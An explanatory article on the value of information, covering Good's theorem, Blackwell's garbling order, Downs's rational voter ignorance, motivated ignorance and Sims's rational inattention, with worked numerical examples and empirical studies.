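# Rational Ignorance, Costly Attention and the Negative Value of Information

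## What is information worth before its cost is counted?

In decision theory and economics, the value of information is how much an agent can expect a decision to improve if they learn something before making it. A farmer who can wait for the forecast before sowing, or a health service that can run a trial before paying for a drug, can estimate this value. Most of the literature treats it as positive or, at worst, zero. Yet agents often turn information down, for two different reasons.

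A shopper who needs a washing machine skips a forty-page product test. The test would probably lead to a better machine, but the improvement isn't worth an evening of reading. A friend offers a second shopper the test's verdict in one sentence, for free, and this shopper would pay the friend to keep quiet. The shop's owner may be listening and raise the price for a customer who knows which machine is good, or the shopper may have bought a machine last week and want to go on liking it. Neither shopper has read the test, so they look the same to an observer, but only the first would accept the verdict if it were free and took no effort to absorb.

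The *gross value* of information is the agent's expected payoff from choosing after learning minus its expected payoff from choosing without learning, before any cost is subtracted. The *net value* is the gross value minus the cost of acquiring and processing the information. *Free information* costs nothing to acquire or process, whether in money, time, effort or accuracy elsewhere. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, use "free" in much the same way, to rule out costs of money, time and opportunity. The advice to look before leaping when looking is free therefore does not require a scholar to read everything on a subject before writing about it.

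The first shopper's refusal is *rational ignorance*, which means not learning something because learning it would cost more than it is worth. Anthony Downs explained uninformed voters this way. The second shopper's information has *genuinely negative value*, meaning that its gross value is below zero and she would do better without it even if it were free.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose between two acts. The safe act pays 0. The risky act pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 100, so its expected payoff is 40 − 60 = −20. Without further information, the agent chooses the safe act and gets 0.

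With a perfect report, the agent would know in advance whether the risky option will succeed. With probability 0.4 it will, and the agent takes it and gets 100. Otherwise the agent chooses the safe option and gets 0. The report raises the agent's expected payoff from 0 to 40, so its gross value is 40.

If the report is right only 80% of the time, whether or not the risk pays, a favourable verdict comes in 44% of cases: 32% in which the risk pays (0.4 × 0.8) and 12% in which it doesn't (0.6 × 0.2). Taking the risk after a favourable verdict therefore adds 100 × (0.32 − 0.12) = 20. After an unfavourable verdict, the risk has only a one-in-seven chance of paying, so the agent stays safe and the report's gross value is 20.

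If reading the weaker report costs 25, its net value is 20 − 25 = −5, and the agent should not read it. The perfect report has a net value of 15 at the same cost. If the cost of reading the weaker report fell to 10, it would also be worth reading, even though its contents would be the same.

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, sets out the standard terms health economists use for these quantities. The expected value of perfect information is 40 here. The expected value of sample information, which comes from data that only partly settle the matter, is 20. The expected net benefit of sampling subtracts the cost of the study and is −5. In the ordinary case, where there is a single probability distribution and the agent is free to choose, only the last can be negative.

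Because the agent is free to ignore the report, its gross value never falls below zero. For accuracies q above 60%, that value is 100q − 60. It reaches zero at 60% and is still zero at 55%, because the agent plays safe whatever the verdict. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage: "the person is free to ignore the observation". Economists call this *free disposal*, the ability to ignore offered information at no cost. If the agent were forced to follow the 55% report, the expected payoff would be 100 × (0.22 − 0.27) = −5. The costly 80% report also yields −5, but lowering the cost of reading would remove only that loss, not the loss from being forced to follow the 55% report.

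### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good showed in a three-page note of 1967 that the pattern in the example is general. *Good's theorem* is the result that, under stated premises, an expected-utility maximiser never does worse in expectation by using free information before choosing. (An expected-utility maximiser weights the payoff of each outcome by its probability and picks the act with the highest total.)

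Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse has one probability of winning given only that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus many more. If both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, why use the second when betting? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar earlier answers, including a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Savage's 1954 book. Frank Ramsey had the idea in the 1920s and wrote it down in two manuscript pages, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge* along with Ramsey's diagram.

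The proof is short. Let P(s) be the probability of state s, P(r | s) the probability of verdict r in that state, and u(a, s) the payoff of act a there. Define

g(a, r) = Σₛ P(s) P(r | s) u(a, s),

which is the share of act a's expected payoff that comes from the cases with verdict r. Adding these shares over all verdicts gives the ordinary expected payoff of a. An agent without the report must pick one act for every case, and gets maxₐ Σᵣ g(a, r). An agent with the report can pick an act for each verdict, and gets Σᵣ maxₐ g(a, r). Let a* be the best single act. It remains available after every verdict, so maxₐ g(a, r) is at least g(a*, r) for each r, and adding up gives

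Σᵣ maxₐ g(a, r) ≥ maxₐ Σᵣ g(a, r).

For the report with 80% accuracy the shares are these:

| Act | Favourable verdict | Unfavourable verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 20 | −40 | −20 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the report, the agent has to choose one row for both columns, and the better row totals 0. With the report, the agent can choose the better entry in each column, for a total of 20 + 0 = 20.

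In words, the average of the best payoffs is at least the best average payoff. Schwarz's blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the correct formulas but reverses the inequality in the accompanying sentence. As worded, the argument would show that information never helps.

The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the verdict. Skyrms adds that they are also equal when the agent is already certain what the verdict will be. Gross value therefore depends on whether the information might change the act. Even a long and accurate report has a gross value of zero if it could not change the act.

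The theorem also follows from the shape of the payoff curve. Let p be the agent's probability that the risk will pay. The best payoff available at belief p is the larger of 0 and 200p − 100, which is flat up to p = 0.5 and then rises. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) gives the general reason for this shape: each act contributes a straight line, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning it never bends downwards. A report replaces the belief 0.4 with a spread of beliefs that average 0.4. The 80% report moves p to 8/11 with probability 0.44 and to 1/7 with probability 0.56. The average of a convex curve over such a spread is never less than the curve's value at the average belief. Here the average is 20, and the value at 0.4 is 0. A report too weak to raise p above 0.5 leaves the best payoff at 0, so it has no gross value.

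### What the proof takes for granted

Since the mathematics is valid, a gross value below zero always means that some premise has failed.

Learning must leave the acts and the states of the world unchanged. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says he lit it a little while ago to check. The test was accurate but used up the match. This premise also fails when other people notice that the agent has learned something and change what they do.

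The agent must also be certain how it will treat what it learns. The proof assumes that the agent will update by conditioning, replacing the probability of each state with its probability given the verdict, and will then maximise the same expected utility as before. Skyrms illustrates how each assumption can fail with a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. These examples are outlandish, but Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that there are good reasons to be uncertain about one's own updating, and that this uncertainty can make it rational to reject free and relevant information.

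The proof assumes that the agent's possible lessons form a partition, meaning that they exclude one another and together cover every case. If the lessons overlap, so do the columns of the table, and their entries no longer add up to the total. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand an onlooker can place only to within one position on either side. When the hand is at 52, the onlooker learns that it is at 51, 52 or 53; when it is at 53, the onlooker learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. These lessons overlap, so the proof does not cover them. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that epistemologists dispute this description, but their complaint is only that a supposed platitude about looking before leaping rests on a contested view of what perception teaches.

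Finally, learning must have no payoff of its own. The proof uses the same utility function, u(a, s), whether or not the agent has read the report. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography and can first read a free, accurate summary that reveals the villain, but knowing the villain would ruin the novel.

There are also more technical conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists countably additive, proper priors among the requirements, which means the agent's initial probabilities must total one and add up correctly even over infinitely many possibilities. The premises are mild for a lone agent choosing between a risky option and a safe one, and such an agent would be mistaken to refuse a free report.

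In the passage that Wheeler quotes, Good himself requires that the cost of "collecting and using this evidence" be small enough to ignore. Because this condition includes the cost of using evidence, his theorem does not cover a report that arrives unasked but takes an evening to read.

### Comparing one source with another

Good's theorem compares some information with none. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell asked when one source is better than another for everybody. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) explains his answer, which relies on the concept of garbling. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone could produce B's signals by adding noise to A's, without looking at the world again. The 80% report is a garbling of the perfect one because someone could produce it by reversing one verdict in five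 at random. Blackwell proved that B is a garbling of A exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their initial beliefs and payoffs, values A at least as highly as B. A blank page is a garbling of any report, so Good's result follows as the limiting case.

The ordering is only partial, because in many pairs of sources neither is a garbling of the other. For example, a strict report might never approve a risk that will fail but approve only half of those that will pay, while a lenient report approves every risk that will pay and half of those that will fail. In the worked example, the strict report has a gross value of 20 and the lenient one 10. If the possible loss is reduced from 100 to 20, the agent would take the risk without any report, with an expected gain of 28. The strict report is then worthless, because the risk is worth taking even after a refusal, while the lenient one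 is worth 6. Neither report is more informative in general, and which one is worth more depends on the decision.

Blackwell's ordering also concerns only gross value. A perfect report that costs 60 to read has a net value of −20, and an agent does better with a garbled version of that report that costs 5.

### How loose wording merges the two refusals

Biologists use the same framework with fitness in place of money. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, model an organism that is unsure which state of nature holds and can observe a cue before it acts. They define the value of information, I, as the expected reproductive value of the best action after the cue minus that of the best action without it. This is gross value, and they prove it non-negative much as Good did. It is zero when only one action can lead to survival, or when the surroundings are so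 constant that there is only one thing to observe. It is also zero in mixed cases, such as when an animal notices a cue but cannot respond to it adequately. In these cases, when they subtract a cost c for collecting information from every payoff that follows collection, they obtain I = −c.

Field and Bonsall describe this as a negative value of information, but the symbol I has shifted from gross value to net value. The gross value in these cases is still zero, and only the net value is negative. The organism's only loss is the cost of acquiring the information. If c were zero, it would be indifferent, whereas an agent for whom the information had negative gross value would still refuse it. The conditions are also narrower than the conclusion needs, since net value is negative whenever the cost exceeds the gross value. The 80% report, for example, is far from useless, but at a cost of 25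 it is not worth reading.

They argue that the value of information should not be separated from the cost of collecting it, because natural selection acts on the whole process. This is right for predicting whether an animal keeps watch tonight, since only the net value matters, but it is less helpful for explaining why. Their own example is sleep. Unlike a resting animal, a sleeping one loses touch with its surroundings. They suggest that in a safe and unchanging period, monitoring has a cost and cannot change the best action, so the animal does better to disconnect. This advantage comes entirely from saving the cost of monitoring, so if monitoring cost nothing, the animal in the model would have no reason to sleep rather than rest.

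In another passage of the same article, Field and Bonsall blur the distinction between bad news and harmful information. They note that the gain from an observation can be negative in typical cases even when its average is positive, and conclude that an organism guided by typical experience would then not benefit from collecting information, even at no cost. They measure this gain as the best expected payoff after the observation minus the best expected payoff before it. In the earlier gamble with a loss of only 20, which is worth 28 to an agent without a report, a perfect report is unfavourable 60% of the time, and the agent's expected payoff then drops from 28 to 0. But the unfavourable report helps the agent, who would otherwise have taken the gamble and lost 20. A rule of thumb that taught organisms to avoid such reports would lower their average payoff by 12.

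Statisticians and philosophers often make the opposite merger, treating any harm from information as a cost of getting it. Wheeler describes the Bayesian lore that every apparent exception to Good's theorem conceals a cost of learning, so an agent only ever has to balance the quality of a choice against the cost of making it. Wheeler rejects this lore, with examples from games and from agents whose probabilities are imprecise. A defender could call the suspense lost in the crime novel a hidden cost of the plot summary, but then the claim that free information never hurts would be true by definition, because any information that hurts would no longer count as free. The claim would no longer depend on the premises used to prove it. If cost covers only acquiring and processing information, the lost suspense belongs to the gross value, because the reader loses it by knowing the plot, however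 easy the plot was to learn. Making information shorter and easier to read is a sensible way to reduce a cost, but a shorter spoiler would still take away the suspense.

Other modellers keep the two quantities separate by finding the cost at which information stops being an advantage. *The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* models competition between two strategies for viruses that infect bacteria, one fixed and one that adapts to information from the environment. When both release 15 new viruses from each cell they burst, the adaptive strategy drives out the fixed one. When the modellers lower that number for the adaptive strategy alone, the adaptive strategy starts to lose somewhere between 12 and 13, so the information in this setting is worth between two and three viruses per burst. The corresponding figure for the 80% report is a reading cost of 20.

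A design from robotics also separates the value of information from its cost. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, consider a robot that must put each of an appliance's cables back in its socket hundreds of steps after seeing how they were arranged. The robot has thousands of stored camera frames to search. They propose that it recall the set of memories with the greatest information value minus a fixed penalty C for each memory. The information value is an estimate of how much those memories would improve the robot's decision, and C can change with the robot's time and energy limits without changing that estimate. Strauss and colleagues have not yet implemented the estimator, and their pilot system instead uses ordinary task rewards to learn which memories to retrieve.

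## Why do voters stay uninformed?

A citizen who reads up before an election spends the time whatever the result, but the reading improves the outcome only if that one vote decides who wins. The economist Anthony Downs used this to explain why so many voters know so little. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), he assumes that each citizen votes for the party he believes will benefit him most. The citizen may not be sure which party that is, and finding out takes time. Downs's journal article of the same year, *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, gives a shorter version of the argument that finding out is irrational for most citizens.

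### The voter's calculation

Downs measures the return on political information by the gain from voting for the right party instead of the wrong one. But unless a single vote decides the election, the same party wins however the citizen votes, and voting correctly gains him nothing. He must therefore multiply the benefit of the right party winning by the chance that his vote decides the election. He can't discount the time and effort of learning in the same way, because he spends them whatever happens.

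Suppose a win by the better party would be worth 10,000 dollars more to a voter than a win by the other, and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election. Voting for the better party instead of the worse one is then worth 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.001 dollars, or a tenth of a cent. Reading is worth less than that, since a voter who reads nothing will still pick the better party some of the time. If ten hours of reading raise her chance of picking it from 50% to 80%, the reading is worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 cents. If she values her time at 20 dollars an hour, it costs her 200 dollars. To break even, she would need a stake of nearly 7 billion dollars or a one-in-fifteen chance of deciding the election.

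The gross value of the reading is still slightly above zero, so hers is a case of rational ignorance.

Downs allows that people pick up some political information without trying, from small talk or from the radio on the way to work. He calls this information "free" even though it takes time to absorb, because he counts that time as part of living in society. His claim concerns any information beyond this, and he lists four reasons a rational citizen might still want more: they may enjoy being informed, expect a very close election, hope to sway other people's votes, or want to lobby the government.

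Since everyone can reason this way, the result is bad for everyone. If most citizens knew which policies served them, a government would have to follow those policies or lose office, and the uninformed would benefit too. But one diligent citizen can't bring this about alone, because her vote is, as Downs puts it, "lost in a sea of other votes" (quoted in DBx 2017). Governments solve a similar problem with national defence by taxing everybody, but Downs thinks they cannot compel people to be well informed, partly because nobody agrees how much each citizen should know.

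The calculation changes if the voter counts other people's gains as her own. Suppose the better party is worth 100 dollars to each of 100 million citizens. The stake is then 10 billion dollars, and the same ten hours have a gross value of 300 dollars, which exceeds their cost. In *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, Gibbons mentions several philosophers and social scientists who argue on such grounds that voting can be rational, especially in swing states. He sides with Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman, who reply that the argument holds only for a small group of people unusually well placed to judge. If an altruist would need hundreds of hours of reading to join that group, the reading may still cost more than it is worth.

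### How much to learn

Downs's rule is to keep gathering information as long as the next piece is worth more than it costs. In 1961 George Stigler worked out the same rule for shoppers comparing prices. Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between 100 and 200 dollars, and each quote takes 6 dollars' worth of time. The lowest price a shopper finds will average 150 dollars after one quote, 133 after two, 125 after three and 120 after four. The third quote saves about 8 dollars and the fourth only 5, so the shopper should stop at three. Someone buying ten of the same item saves ten times as much with each quote and should get twelve quotes.

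The voter in the example should gather no information, because even the first hour costs more than all ten could return. Stigler's and Downs's rules both concern how much information to acquire. *Electoral Accountability and Selection with Personalized Information Aggregation* (2020) points out that in the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims pioneered, agents also choose what kind of information to acquire.

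### Higher stakes and cheaper information

People who follow this rule learn more when more depends on their choice or when learning costs less. For voters, however, the numbers start so far apart that large changes make little difference:

| Case | Gross value of reading | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.03 cents | 200 dollars |
| Stake of 100,000 dollars | 0.3 cents | 200 dollars |
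| Chance of deciding of one in 10,000 | 30 cents | 200 dollars |
| Six minutes of reading instead of ten hours | 0.03 cents | 2 dollars |

If Downs is right, an important election, or a fairly close one, should hardly motivate people to study. A reward for studying that they receive whoever wins should have more effect. Making information easier to get should matter mostly to people who want it for reasons other than affecting the result, such as enjoyment or a sense of duty.

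*When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* reports extensive ignorance among voters in the 2000 US presidential election, even though the race was extremely close and controversial, which might have led people to learn more. This is consistent with the table, but also with a theory in which voters never think about the odds.

Brazil offers a better test, since voting there is optional at 16 and 17 and compulsory from 18. Compulsion doesn't make any one vote more likely to decide the election, so on Downs's account it gives people no reason to learn about politics. Some rival theories hold that people learn about politics to avoid blaming themselves for a mistaken vote, in which case people forced to vote should do so too. De Leon and Rizzi (2013), in *A Test for the Rational Ignorance Hypothesis*, surveyed 5,562 students in São Paulo in the days after the first round of the 2010 presidential election and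 compared those just over 18 with those just under. The obligation raised turnout by 15 to 27 percentage points, but they found no significant effect of voting on scores in a political quiz.

Their estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 9 points lower to 10 points higher, so the data can't exclude an effect as large as the 7 points by which voters in general outscored non-voters. An earlier draft, de Leon and Rizzi's *The Consequences of Being Forced to Vote* (2012), reported that the obligation made citizens significantly more informed. Their estimate is therefore only weak support for Downs. De Leon and Rizzi also cite laboratory elections in which compulsory voting led people to acquire more costly information. They object that these elections had only three to seven participants and so lacked the realism of a large one. But a single vote can easily decide an election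 that small, so Downs would expect the participants to pay for information.

Direct rewards improve people's scores on political knowledge questions. Shortly before the 2004 US election, Prior and Lupia, in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, asked 1,220 Americans, randomly divided into four groups, 14 questions about politics. People with one minute per question and no pay got 4.5 right on average. The average was 5.0 with a dollar per correct answer, 5.4 with a day to answer, and 5.6 with both. People had little time to learn anything in one minute, so the half-point gain from pay under that limit mainly shows that they searched their memories harder. The extra day comes closer to Downs's subject because it let people look things up. Those who seldom followed politics went from 3.5 to 4.6 with a day and a dollar per correct answer, so part of their ignorance came from not having looked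 things up.

People may not seek out information even when access is free. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) reports a field experiment in which Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing internet censorship for 18 months. Fewer than 5% of the students who received no further encouragement used the tools to read foreign news, according to a summary from Stanford, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* Others also received newsletters and paid news quizzes for four months. Their reading of the *New York Times* Chinese site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. These students weren't preparing to vote, however, and the news still took time to read.

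Chatbots reduce the effort of reading about politics. Users of an experimental voting-advice chatbot in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) said that it made complex terminology easier to handle, and their median rating of their own gain in political understanding was 5 out of 7. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that politics accounts for only 3–4% of conversations in two collections of chatbot use. Where media and internet access are more constrained, the political share is higher and users seek information more often. This pattern would be expected if people turn to chatbots when other sources are harder to use, although the comparison is only descriptive.

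### Well-read and misinformed

Rational ignorance explains why some people ignore politics, but it is less good at explaining why others follow politics closely and are still confidently wrong. They have already put in the time that Downs expects them to save. If voters only lacked information, one might expect their errors to scatter around the truth and their opinions to be tentative.

In The Hastings Center's *Motivated Ignorance*, the philosopher Daniel Williams calls ignorance *acquisitional* when a person avoids the cost of acquiring knowledge, and *motivated* when the person does not want to have it. Some motives are personal, such as the wish to avoid anxiety about global warming, and others are social. Where a community treats a belief as a sign of loyalty, a member who learns that the belief is false may lose friends.

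The small probability that one vote decides an election, which Downs relies on, also strengthens Williams's argument. Suppose reading about climate change has a 1% chance of changing a voter's mind, and she would then lose friendships she values at 1,000 dollars. The expected loss is 10 dollars, while the gain from a better vote is 0.03 cents. The gross value of the reading is therefore about −10 dollars, and she would refuse it even if it took no time. Useful knowledge can outweigh some discomfort when a decision matters a great deal to the person making it, but a better-informed vote brings the voter almost no benefit.

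Williams cites Dan Kahan's research on public opinion about climate change as evidence. General scientific literacy barely predicts whether people accept the scientific consensus, but political identity predicts it well. People who score highest on tests of careful reasoning are also the most divided. A lack of information or effort would not produce this pattern.

A defender of Downs could start with his 1957 article, where he writes that persuaders provide only the facts that favour their own side, and so can mislead people without saying anything false. A voter who relies on free information from persuaders would then make systematic errors rather than random ones. The defender could add that people who follow politics for enjoyment don't necessarily check what they read, because checking is tedious and its benefit still depends on the tiny chance of deciding the election. A voter can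 therefore read a lot about politics and still be rationally ignorant of the truth.

Surveys may also exaggerate how misinformed people are. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded* describes two experiments by John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber. In the first, paying people for correct answers shrank the gap between the answers of different parties' supporters by about 55%. In the second, paying them for "don't know" answers as well shrank it by 80%. Many respondents had apparently been showing support for their party, or guessing in its favour, without firmly believing what they said.

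These replies weaken the case for motivated ignorance but do not refute it. Gibbons cites evidence that people will give up a chance to win money to avoid opposing political views, which biased sources alone would not explain. It is unclear whether they dislike what they might learn or just the reading, which would be a cost of acquiring the information. Finding out requires testing whether people still refuse information that costs nothing to acquire. Williams claims only that motivated ignorance is a significant part of voter ignorance, and he accepts Downs's explanation for people with no interest in politics.

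### Do voters need to know the odds?

Other critics doubt that voters choose to stay uninformed. Cato Unbound's *ignorance yes rational no* (2013) argues that the low odds of deciding an election can explain what voters do only if voters are aware of those odds. Gibbons reports that most people who decline to register don't say that their vote would make no difference. On this view, political ignorance is *radical*, meaning that people don't know what they are missing and never considered finding out.

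Gibbons argues that both accounts are partly right. A person who hears colleagues discuss a candidate's economic plan and doesn't look it up has made a choice, perhaps just because she would rather do something else. She need not have estimated the odds. But she has probably never heard of the academic debate about the Lockean proviso, John Locke's condition on acquiring property, so she has never decided to ignore it. Gibbons adds that people can respond to incentives without noticing, so one person's ignorance can be both rational and radical.

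This preserves Downs's conclusion without relying on an implausible psychology, but it makes "rational" very broad. Gibbons's reasons for choosing ignorance include lack of time as well as the wish to avoid stress or to protect beliefs that one's friends approve of. Quick and effortless information would remove only the first reason. The term therefore covers both rational ignorance as Downs meant it and cases where the information itself has negative value.

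Gibbons argues that incentives can work even against radical ignorance, in which people don't seek information because they have never heard of it. People offered money for passing a civics exam would learn from the offer both that the information exists and what it is worth to them. Difficulty limits the effect of incentives more than unawareness does. A large prize can get someone to learn the length of a senator's term, but it may not enable anyone to predict the effects of a complicated reform.

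### Judging information before having it

The critics' objection raises the more general puzzle of how an agent can know what information is worth before learning it. Downs answers that the agent can use expected costs and returns. Stigler's shopper doesn't know what the next seller will charge, but needs only a rough idea of the spread of prices to decide whether to ask.

For deciding how to vote, no information can be worth more to a voter than her stake in the outcome multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the election. In the example, that is a tenth of a cent. The limit also applies to facts she has never heard of. If her stake is a hundred times larger than she thinks, the limit rises only to ten cents.

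The ceiling doesn't apply to information that also bears on private decisions. After reading uncensored news, the students in Beijing were 64% more likely to plan on graduate study abroad, a decision they could make themselves. The researchers concluded that the students' demand had been low because they underestimated what the news was worth to them, not because they were afraid or uninterested in politics.

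Such a mistake can be rational. On Williams's standard, a decision to stay ignorant is rational when the agent's estimate of the costs and benefits responds to her evidence, even if the information later proves to have been worth getting. She need not make the estimate consciously or work it out in figures, which could take more effort than it saves. A student who had never seen an uncensored newspaper had little evidence of its value and could reasonably leave it unread. If friends then told her how it had changed their plans, and she still assumed it was useless and gave their reports no weight, her ignorance would no longer be rational by this standard.

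## How does rational inattention put a price on attention?

Stigler's shopper spends time getting each price quote, and Downs's voter spends hours reading. But people also neglect readily available information. Anyone with a phone can look up the latest inflation figure in a minute, yet firms and households react to inflation slowly. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) models such delays. In the model, a person's actions can respond to observable information only through a channel of limited capacity, much as a slow internet connection carries only so many bits per second.

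Sims (2006) adds in *Rational Inattention* that this one capacity has to serve all of a person's decisions. Although the inflation figure is freely available, attending to it leaves less capacity for everything else, which makes the person less accurate about other things. *Rational inattention* is the theory that agents choose what to notice, and how precisely, by weighing better decisions against this loss of accuracy.

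Sims separates the cost of processing information from the cost of "wiring", such as a subscription or a telephone line, and from the cost of investigating what nobody yet knows. The head of a drug company might order a clinical trial, ask a focus group to choose between two packages, or step outside to see if it's raining. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand, each of these yields one bit of information, though a trial costs far more than checking for rain. Sims therefore uses bits only for wiring and processing costs, not for the cost of investigation.

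### Measuring what an agent takes in

A price needs a unit, and Sims took one from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. The *entropy* of a belief measures how uncertain it is. If the states have probabilities P(s), the entropy is

H = −Σₛ P(s) ln P(s).

The term −ln P(s) is large when state s is improbable, so entropy is the average surprise of learning the truth. It is zero for someone who is already certain and ln 2, or 0.693, for someone waiting for a fair coin to land. Entropy is measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural and in *bits* when it is base 2. One bit equals 0.693 nats.

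*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing another. In the worked example, the risky act pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 100, while the safe act pays 0. The agent starts with an entropy of 0.673 nats, and the perfect report removes all of it. The report with 80% accuracy leaves an average of 0.487 nats, so its mutual information with the state is 0.186 nats. A surprising verdict can leave an agent more uncertain than before, but the average uncertainty across all verdicts is never higher than it was at the start.

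The 55% report carries about 0.005 nats of information but has a gross value of zero, so the amount of information in a report does not measure its value.

### The agent's problem

Sims mostly studied choices along a continuous scale, such as how much to spend. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay worked out the theory for an agent who picks one act from a list. The agent can design any report it likes, covering some things in detail and ignoring others, but each nat of information reduces its payoff by λ (lambda).

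Matějka and McKay prove that the best design never includes two different verdicts that lead to the same act, since the agent would then be paying to tell them apart for nothing. Each verdict amounts to a recommendation of one act, so the reports can drop out of the problem. Let p(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes act a in state s, and p(a) how often it takes that act overall. The agent chooses the probabilities p(a | s) to maximise

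Σₛ P(s) Σₐ p(a | s) u(a, s) − λI,

where I is the mutual information between acts and states:

I = Σₛ P(s) Σₐ p(a | s) ln [p(a | s) / p(a)].

The first part is the expected payoff, and λI is the amount subtracted for attention. If the agent acts the same way in every state, then p(a | s) equals p(a) for every action and state, so every logarithm is zero and nothing is subtracted.

The solution comes from comparing benefits and costs at the margin. In state s, moving a little probability towards act a adds to the expected payoff in proportion to u(a, s), and adds to the bill in proportion to λ ln [p(a | s) / p(a)]. At the best plan, the difference between the two is the same for every act the agent ever takes, which gives

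p(a | s) = p(a) exp(u(a, s)/λ) / Σₖ p(k) exp(u(k, s)/λ),

with k running over all the acts. This is a weighted version of the *logit* rule that economists have long used to describe choices among products or modes of transport. An act becomes more likely in states where it pays more, but its overall frequency p(a) also counts. When attention is cheap, payoffs dominate. When it is expensive, the agent mostly does what looked best beforehand. If all the acts looked alike beforehand, the weights are equal and the ordinary logit rule results. Engh (2026) derives these results again from optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the least cost, and extends them to arbitrary sets of acts.

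### Solving the risky-act example

The overall frequencies are part of the solution, because each p(a) must equal the average of p(a | s) over the states. Suppose λ is 91 per nat. Then exp(100/91) is almost exactly 3, so the risky act has a factor of 3 in the good state and 1/3 in the bad one, while the safe act has a factor of 1 in both. If the agent takes the risk with overall probability p, the rule gives a probability of 3p/(1 + 2p) in the good state and p/(3 − 2p) in the bad one. Their average has to equal p:

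0.4 × 3p/(1 + 2p) + 0.6 × p/(3 − 2p) = p.

In the solution with attention, the agent takes the risk with overall probability p = 0.3. It does so 56% of the time in the good state and 12.5% of the time in the bad one. Before the cost of attention, its expected payoff is 100 × (0.4 × 0.5625 − 0.6 × 0.125) = 15. The agent takes in 0.111 nats of information, which cost about 10, so its net payoff is about 5.

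At the same price per nat, the ready-made reports do worse:

| Report | Gross value | Nats | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0.673 | 61.2 | −21.2 |
| 80% accurate | 20 | 0.186 | 16.9 | 3.1 |
| 55% accurate | 0 | 0.005 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| The agent's own design | 15 | 0.111 | 10.1 | 4.9 |

The agent's own report misses many good opportunities but rarely recommends a bad risk. Its recommendation is right three-quarters of the time, whichever act it recommends.

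As λ rises, p falls, and it reaches zero when the average of the risky act's factors is no more than 1. With x = exp(100/λ), the borderline is 0.4x + 0.6/x = 1, which gives x = 1.5 and λ = 100/ln 1.5, or about 247 per nat. Above that price, the agent pays no attention and always plays safe. Just below it, attention adds very little value. At 200 per nat, the agent takes the risk in 14% of good cases and 6% of bad ones, for a net value of 0.2. It makes fewer rash choices than at 91 only because it rarely takes the risk at all.

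### A fixed capacity or a price per unit

Sims's original agent has a fixed capacity for information instead of a unit cost. For a single decision, the two descriptions are equivalent. An agent that can take in at most 0.111 nats, and has no other use for them, also takes the risk 56% of the time in the good state and 12.5% in the bad one. The figure of 91 is then a *shadow price*, the rate at which a little more capacity would raise the agent's payoff. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets the unit cost similarly, as the value of a manager's attention for other tasks.

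A fixed amount of attention and a fixed price per nat lead to different choices when the payoffs change. If the risky act wins or loses 200 instead of 100, an agent with a fixed 0.111 nats makes the same choices, so its gross value doubles from 15 to 30. An agent facing a price of 91 per nat acquires three times as much information. It takes the risk 84% of the time in the good state and 6% in the bad one, which raises its gross value to 60, against a cost of about 32. Doubling the payoffs has the same effect on its choices as halving λ.

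A fixed capacity also links unrelated decisions. In their review *Rational Inattention* (2021, final version 2023), Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt describe a model in which trouble in one financial market draws investors' attention away from a healthy one. Investors become less certain about the healthy market, and its prices fall. With a constant price per nat, they would take in more information about the troubled market without paying less attention to the healthy one. Neither assumption is quite realistic, because people can concentrate harder when it matters but also get tired. Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest a cost that rises more steeply as an agent takes in more information.

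### Slow responses and ignored options

Sims's original puzzle was slowness, and a price on attention produces it directly. Suppose a firm wants its own price to follow its costs, and loses r times the square of any gap between them. If changes in cost are normally distributed with variance σ², the firm passes on, on average, a fraction

1 − λ/(2rσ²)

of each change, or nothing at all when this is negative. Suppose the firm passes on 20% of a change with a variance of 1. By the same formula it passes on 92% of a change with a variance of 10. When conditions drift over time, its response also peaks late and its mistakes persist.

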